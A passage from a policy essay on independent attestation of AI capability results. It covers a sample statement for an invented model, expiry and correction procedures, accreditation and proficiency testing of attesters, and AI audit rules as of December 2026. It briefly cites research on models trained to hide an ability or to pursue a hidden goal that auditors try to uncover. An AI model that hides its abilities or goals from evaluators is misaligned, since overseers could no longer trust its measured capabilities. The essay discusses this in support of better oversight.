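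Canada's institute wrote about interpretation for the same network, now also abbreviated AAIMES. The network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval.

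The Canadian post advises evaluators to withhold hazardous material, methods of evading safeguards and a large part of the test set. They can still describe how they built and checked the hidden questions and publish invented examples. The post suggests different amounts of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need full findings to fix weaknesses. Giving developers full findings makes sense for safety testing, but a capability attester can't reuse failed tasks after showing them to the developer.

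Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. For a capability result, the attester would be a safer choice to write the summary, since what it leaves out can change a reader's impression. Brundage and colleagues also go further than the network's guide and the Canadian post by asking for the conditions under which a result stops being valid.

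### A sample statement

The model, companies and benchmark in this example are invented.

> Calder Testing ran Norfield's model Larch 2.1 on 400 unrelated, unpublished coding tasks from FaultFix 3 on 2–9 March 2027. It solved 280. With reasonable assurance and 95% confidence, its success rate on such tasks lies between 65% and 75% under these conditions: Calder's harness 1.4, no internet, high reasoning effort, 2 million tokens and one attempt per task, safeguards on.
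>
> Calder registered the plan beforehand and made no other scored run. It bought answers anonymously to confirm that customers get this version. Norfield provided interface access and test logs, which Calder assumed were complete. Norfield redacted one paragraph, on training, that doesn't affect the range. A central fund paid Calder. One tester left Norfield in 2024.
>
> This statement doesn't cover safety, or what Larch could do with other software. It expires on 9 September 2027, or earlier if Norfield changes the model, its tools or its token limit, or Calder finds a fault that moves the range. Check Calder's register first.
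>
> Signed for Calder Testing, 16 March 2027

The Wilson interval for 280 out of 400 is 65.3% to 74.3%, and Calder rounded it outwards.

| Part of the statement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Version number and anonymous purchases | Norfield selling a weaker model under the attested name |
| 280 out of 400 | Readers having to accept Calder's arithmetic |
| "On such tasks" | Norfield quoting the range as general coding ability |
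| Range, confidence and assurance | Readers treating 70% as exact |
| Harness, effort, budget, attempts and safeguards | Comparisons with scores from an easier set-up |
| Registered plan and single run | Calder or Norfield choosing the best of several runs |
| Access, and the assumption about logs | Readers believing that Calder checked everything |
| Redaction and its effect | Norfield hiding a result behind confidentiality |
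| Payment and the former employee | Readers learning of a conflict only after relying on the result |
| What the statement doesn't cover | Norfield advertising it as a safety certificate, or readers taking 75% as the most the model can do |
| Expiry and register | Norfield quoting an old result for a changed product |

A statement this short needs a longer report to support it. Under ISAE 3000, that report would also describe the criteria, the work done, each party's responsibilities, and the ethical and quality rules that Calder follows. If Calder hired outside programmers to mark answers, it would still be fully responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) amended the rules on outside experts for work that begins on or after 15 December 2026, so an attester should use the newer text.

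### What should end a statement

Accountants usually sign a statement about a fixed period or date, and the IAASB doesn't require them to keep checking afterwards. But an AI developer can change its product the day after the statement is signed. Brundage and colleagues warn that adding a tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to another model can matter even when the weights stay the same.

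| Event | Does the range still describe what Calder tested? | What Calder should do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes, for version 2.1 | End the statement for the product and offer a new test |
| New tools, filters or routing | Yes, for the old set-up | Suspend the statement until a new sample shows whether the score has moved |
| Higher budget | Yes, at 2 million tokens | End it for the product and test at the new limit |
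| Flawed benchmark | Perhaps not | Recalculate the range, or withdraw the statement |
| Better elicitation method | Yes, in the named harness | Keep the range for that harness, but void any claim about the model's maximum |

A better elicitation method most undermines claims of low capability. When OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the old score remained correct for the old settings, but the new one would have disproved any statement that Sol could do no better.

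Developers should have to tell the attester about changes in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also caution auditors against overreacting, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change in capability should trigger a new test. A quick re-check can't reliably detect small changes. Calder would need 400 new tasks because Norfield's servers have already received the first 400, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be about 6 points.

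A fixed expiry date covers cases where a change goes unreported or test questions leak. Six months is a judgement call. A shorter period would suit a claim that a dangerous capability is low, because people keep looking for ways to raise the score. A claim of high capability can safely last longer, provided the product stays the same.

### Correction and withdrawal

ISAE 3000 requires accountants to "respond appropriately" if they later learn something that might have changed their report. An attester needs a more specific procedure and should publish it before signing anything.

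1. Anyone can report a fault. If it could move the range, the attester marks the statement "under review" in its public register within two working days.
2. The attester gives the developer ten working days to comment. The developer can correct facts but can't veto the outcome, and its reply goes on the record.
3. The attester recalculates the range from its stored results or, if those aren't enough, runs the test again.
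4. It issues a corrected statement if the evidence still supports a range. It withdraws the statement if it tested the wrong model, relied on false records, or can't tell the sound tasks from the faulty ones.
5. It publishes the old and new wording together, with the date and the reason. The contract obliges the developer to correct its advertising.

Suppose a programmer shows that 20 of Calder's 400 tasks reject correct answers, and Larch had failed 15 of them and passed 5. Without those tasks, Larch solved 275 out of 380, or 72.4%, and the range becomes 67% to 77%. Calder would correct the statement. If a third of the tasks looked doubtful and reviewers disagreed about which ones, Calder should withdraw the statement.

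Keeping the old wording visible lets readers see what changed. On OpenAI's launch page for Astra, they needed archived copies to do that. The international network recommends numbering each version of a test so that readers can tell a small fix from a new design, and the same system would work for statements. The attester also has to keep its evidence. Accountants ordinarily keep their working papers for at least five years, and must record who changed them and why.

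### How people will misuse it

A developer could advertise a result as "independently attested" and leave out the conditions. Careful wording in the statement can't prevent that, but the contract can require the developer to quote the range with its conditions.

Careful wording helps well-meaning readers more. A buyer may see 65% to 75% for Larch and 70% to 80% for a rival and conclude that the rival is better, or that the two are equal. The ranges support neither conclusion, and if the harnesses differ, the buyer shouldn't compare the ranges at all. Putting the conditions in the same sentence as the range, as Calder does, makes them harder to miss.

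The IAASB warns against using phrases such as "we certify" and "we verify" in reports that give no opinion, because these phrases imply one. It also warns against vague terms such as "significant", and tells accountants to refuse the work if they know that the client chose the procedures to bias readers. An attester could apply the same rule to a developer that requests only the benchmark its model does best on.

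A finding of "no evidence that the model can" do something dangerous is easily shortened in headlines to "the model can't." If the model failed all 80 independent tasks, the statement should give that count and add that, for the methods the attester tried, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.7%.

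## Accrediting and supervising the attesters

A signed statement is only as reliable as its attester. Readers of Calder's statement can check the arithmetic, but they can't tell whether Calder's staff set up the harness properly or were lenient with a client. Other fields deal with this by testing attesters before they may sign anything and re-examining some of their work afterwards.

### Laboratory accreditation

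A laboratory that wants to prove its competence applies to an accreditation body, usually under ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors watch the staff carry out tests and trace a few old results back through the records. They check that the laboratory has validated its methods and calibrated its equipment, and that it can calculate the uncertainty of its results. They also look for pressure from clients or a parent company. Accreditation covers only a published list of tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't claim accreditation for DNA tests.

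Someone also has to check the accreditation body. In the European Union, accreditors from other countries evaluate each national body. Each country has only one, which must be non-profit and may not compete with those of other countries, so laboratories, though they compete for customers, have little opportunity to look for a lenient accreditor.

Much of this would work for AI. An attester's list might contain "coding tasks from FaultFix 3", and the assessors could pick an old statement and ask the attester to recalculate the range from the transcripts. They would catch lost records, untested grading software and wrong formulas. But AI evaluators, unlike chemists measuring lead, have no agreed methods for elicitation, so the assessors would have no standard for judging that part of the work.

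### Giving every laboratory the same sample

Accredited laboratories also have to compare their results with other laboratories' where they can, usually through proficiency testing. An organiser sends identical samples to all of them and gives each result a score:

z = (reported result − reference value)/σ

where σ is the spread the organiser expects between competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score beyond ±3 is a failure, and anything in between is a warning.

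Suppose several attesters run the same model on the same 400 tasks in the same harness. The organiser measures a success rate of 62% in its own repeated runs and sets the standard deviation (σ) at 2 points. An attester that reports 65% has a z-score of 1.5 and passes. One that reports 67% gets a warning, and one that reports 55% fails, perhaps because its software cut off long answers.

That exercise tests whether attesters can follow instructions. To test elicitation, the organiser could let them choose the harness and give them a model in which it has deliberately hidden an ability, such as van der Weij's password-locked models. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data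 succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but a supervisor should give all attesters the same access before blaming one for a miss.

Laboratories also take more care when they know they are being tested, according to *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985). The researchers sent disguised samples to 13 laboratories that screened urine for methadone clinics. Individual laboratories missed between 19% and 100% of the samples containing amphetamines, and between 0% and 100% of those containing cocaine. A supervisor of AI attesters could arrange a disguised test with a developer's help, by submitting an older, well-measured model under a new name.

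### Joint tests by the AI institutes

The nearest AI counterpart is the joint testing by government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the network's first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. The second exercise tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. They held up better in some languages than in others, and AI graders didn't always agree with human ones. The third covered AI agents, with one group studying fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another hacking. Its organisers were mainly interested in problems of method, not in the scores.

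None of these exercises was a proficiency test, because they had no reference value to show which institute was wrong when results disagreed, and no institute could fail.

In December 2024, the American and British institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and their results differed on whether it was better at hacking than the best older model. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best older model solved 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, o1 solved 36% and the best older model solved 46%. Both results could be right, because the institutes used different tasks and set-ups, and the American gap was only four tasks. If both institutes had also run a shared set of tasks alongside their own, they could have seen how much of the difference came from the testers.

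According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members couldn't agree on how flexible a report template should be, and have not settled how to test whole AI systems rather than models. An accreditation body would need answers to such questions before it could fail an attester for reporting or testing differently.

### Inspecting the auditors

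Accounting firms used to review each other. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 despite clean audits from Arthur Andersen, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and funded by compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose some audits, read the working papers and question the auditors.

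The inspectors found that the auditor had signed without enough evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. They look for risky audits to review, so the share among all audits is probably lower. A badly supported opinion can also still be correct.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied whether inspection improves audits of companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. In 2010, inspectors had found inadequate evidence in 46 of 309 such audits at the largest firms. DeFond and Lennox compared changes within each firm with changes at other firms over the same period. When inspectors found more faults at a firm, it went on to reject more clients' controls. The increase included clients whose accounts were misstated, so the auditors weren't simply becoming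 more cautious. They also charged more, which is consistent with extra work. The inspectors didn't choose firms at random, so something else might have prompted both the findings and the improvement, but the comparison rules out fixed differences between firms and trends that affected all firms equally.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after Congress set up the board. The auditors that left were worse on average than those that stayed, so their exit was probably good for investors. AI has far fewer evaluators, and a strict inspector could drive all of them out of some fields.

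Firms also have an incentive to find out in advance which of their work will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would inspect, partly by hiring people from the board, and revised some of the audit files before the inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams. An AI supervisor would need to choose statements for inspection at short notice and require attesters to lock their transcripts when they sign.

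### The PIP breast implants

European law on medical devices let manufacturers choose and pay their own certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system from 1997. PIP later began filling implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then at least 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

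According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined its business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. The woman who brought the case argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the silicone. The court held that the law didn't generally require surprise visits or product tests, though a certifier had to act if it had evidence of a problem. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

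The case doesn't prove that the fee caused the failure. A certifier assigned and paid by the state might also have missed the fraud if it visited only by appointment and read only what PIP showed it. But a certifier that wants to keep a client has little reason to do more than the law requires, and here the law required far too little. EU rules now require certifiers to visit device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. A supervisor of AI attesters should require the equivalents, which would be buying a model's answers anonymously and checking the developer's computing logs.

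### The rules in December 2026

Governments have started to write rules on outside examination of AI developers. The table covers three American states, the EU and the White House.

| Rule | Who must be examined | By whom | On what | From when | Capability results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | An auditor the developer hires each year | Compliance with its duties on catastrophic risk | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Indirectly |
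| California SB 813 | Nobody | State-designated organisations, if a developer wants one | Risks of an AI system | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Possibly |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody new | Registered auditors only | Internal controls needed to comply with California law | 1 January 2029 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part in risk assessments | 1 January 2027 | Summaries only |
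| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Large-scale risks | August 2025; EU enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, for dangerous capabilities |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work | Signed 29 September 2026 | Indirectly |

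None of these rules requires an outsider to attest to a capability range. Illinois has the strongest duty and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and bans materially misleading statements about such risk. Both duties are in the section that the auditor has to check, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the evidence behind a claim that a model can't help to build a weapon, but would have no reason to look at a coding score.

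The Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but no official body assesses this. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which AI evaluation doesn't yet have. The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat once chose theirs.

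California has divided the supervision of auditors between two laws. One of them, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), sets up a register of auditors. It bars people from discussing a job with a company while they are working on its audit, which AEF-1's checklist does not cover. It also bars them from auditing work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must report gaps in their access and keep their evidence for ten years, and the state can remove them from the register. However, they only have to list any accreditations they hold, and nobody tests their competence before they register.

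SB 813 is closer to accreditation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state must also have procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. The law doesn't require proficiency tests or independent repetition of a designated organisation's work. A developer's main legal incentive to hire one of these organisations is that a court may consider the audit in a lawsuit over harm, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

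The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act required an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, dropped this requirement. But the final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, charges large developers a share of the cost of the state office that enforces it. The same kind of levy could fund a supervisor of attesters.

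The EU code covers capability most directly, because its signatories must evaluate what their models can do and bring in outside evaluators. A developer is excused from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception means developers can benefit from a shortage of attesters. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, the law behind it, lets the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint experts to test it.

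The White House Accord is the loosest arrangement. It does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

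### Three designs for a supervisor

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, overseen by a nonprofit board like the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to the board's standards, and the board could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors could earn certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. Business Standard reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and that review could later become compulsory. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and agents' attempts to get around safeguards, with updates every quarter. The scheme would apply to leading models from any country, open or closed, but not to lesser models from start-ups and universities.

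In the third design, governments do the testing, as UK AISI and CAISI already do for some models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of leading models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Capacity is a problem for all three. Private auditing can grow fastest if customers or the law create demand. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law needs. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors fill gaps in expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia, and that governments increase demand by requiring audits of the AI they buy. Hassabis's body would have rich funders, but its 30-day window is short, since even an AAL-1 audit can take a few months and several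 developers may release models in the same month. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, more than most nonprofit evaluators, despite government pay scales.

Each design draws on different expertise. Developers' engineers know best how to get good performance from a model, which favours an industry body, though they would be testing their employers' rivals. Governments know things about nuclear and biological weapons that they can't share with a private firm. Brundage and colleagues reply that governments may lack the skill and speed to do everything alone, which is a reason to use private auditors alongside governments rather than in place of them.

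Government testing is the most exposed to politics. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report their safety tests. A voluntary review replaced it 17 months later. Supporters of state laws argue that these laws can fill the gap. The sponsor of SB 813 said California was taking the lead because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A board outside the government has only limited protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision was removed only because Senate rules didn't allow it in that kind of bill.

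An industry body is the most exposed to capture, because the companies it examines would pay for it. The best precedent for it is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects their plants and reports the results to their chief executives. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with real improvements, which he attributes to every company's fear that an accident at another company's plant would close its own. He also thinks it needed a federal regulator behind it. AI developers may share that fear about a catastrophe, but not about evaluation scores, which they use to compete for customers.

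Private auditors also depend on developers' money, and TÜV Rheinland's work for PIP shows the risk of letting the client choose the examiner when nobody checks the examiner's work. Brundage and colleagues would address this through disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, cooling-off periods, and new ways of paying auditors. But some of them have their own interest in accreditation because they work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups that would probably apply for it. The board should therefore keep people from such groups in the minority, as the PCAOB does by allowing only two accountants among its five members.

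Government institutes don't take developers' fees, but those without legal powers still depend on developers to keep granting them access. The EU's power to demand access removes most of that dependence. The institutes also don't currently act as attesters. The UK institute said when it was set up that it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe, though an attester doesn't have to declare systems safe either.

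A PCAOB-style board looks the strongest of the three for capability results, because it is the only one in which somebody routinely checks the testers' work. It would be stronger still if government institutes supplied the reference models for proficiency tests and repeated a sample of the results. The board should publish attesters' proficiency scores for a year or two before refusing anyone accreditation, since a strict standard at the start could leave nobody to do the work. The legal deadlines do not follow this order. Illinois developers must hire auditors from January 2028, the same date by which California must finish writing its criteria for a good auditor.
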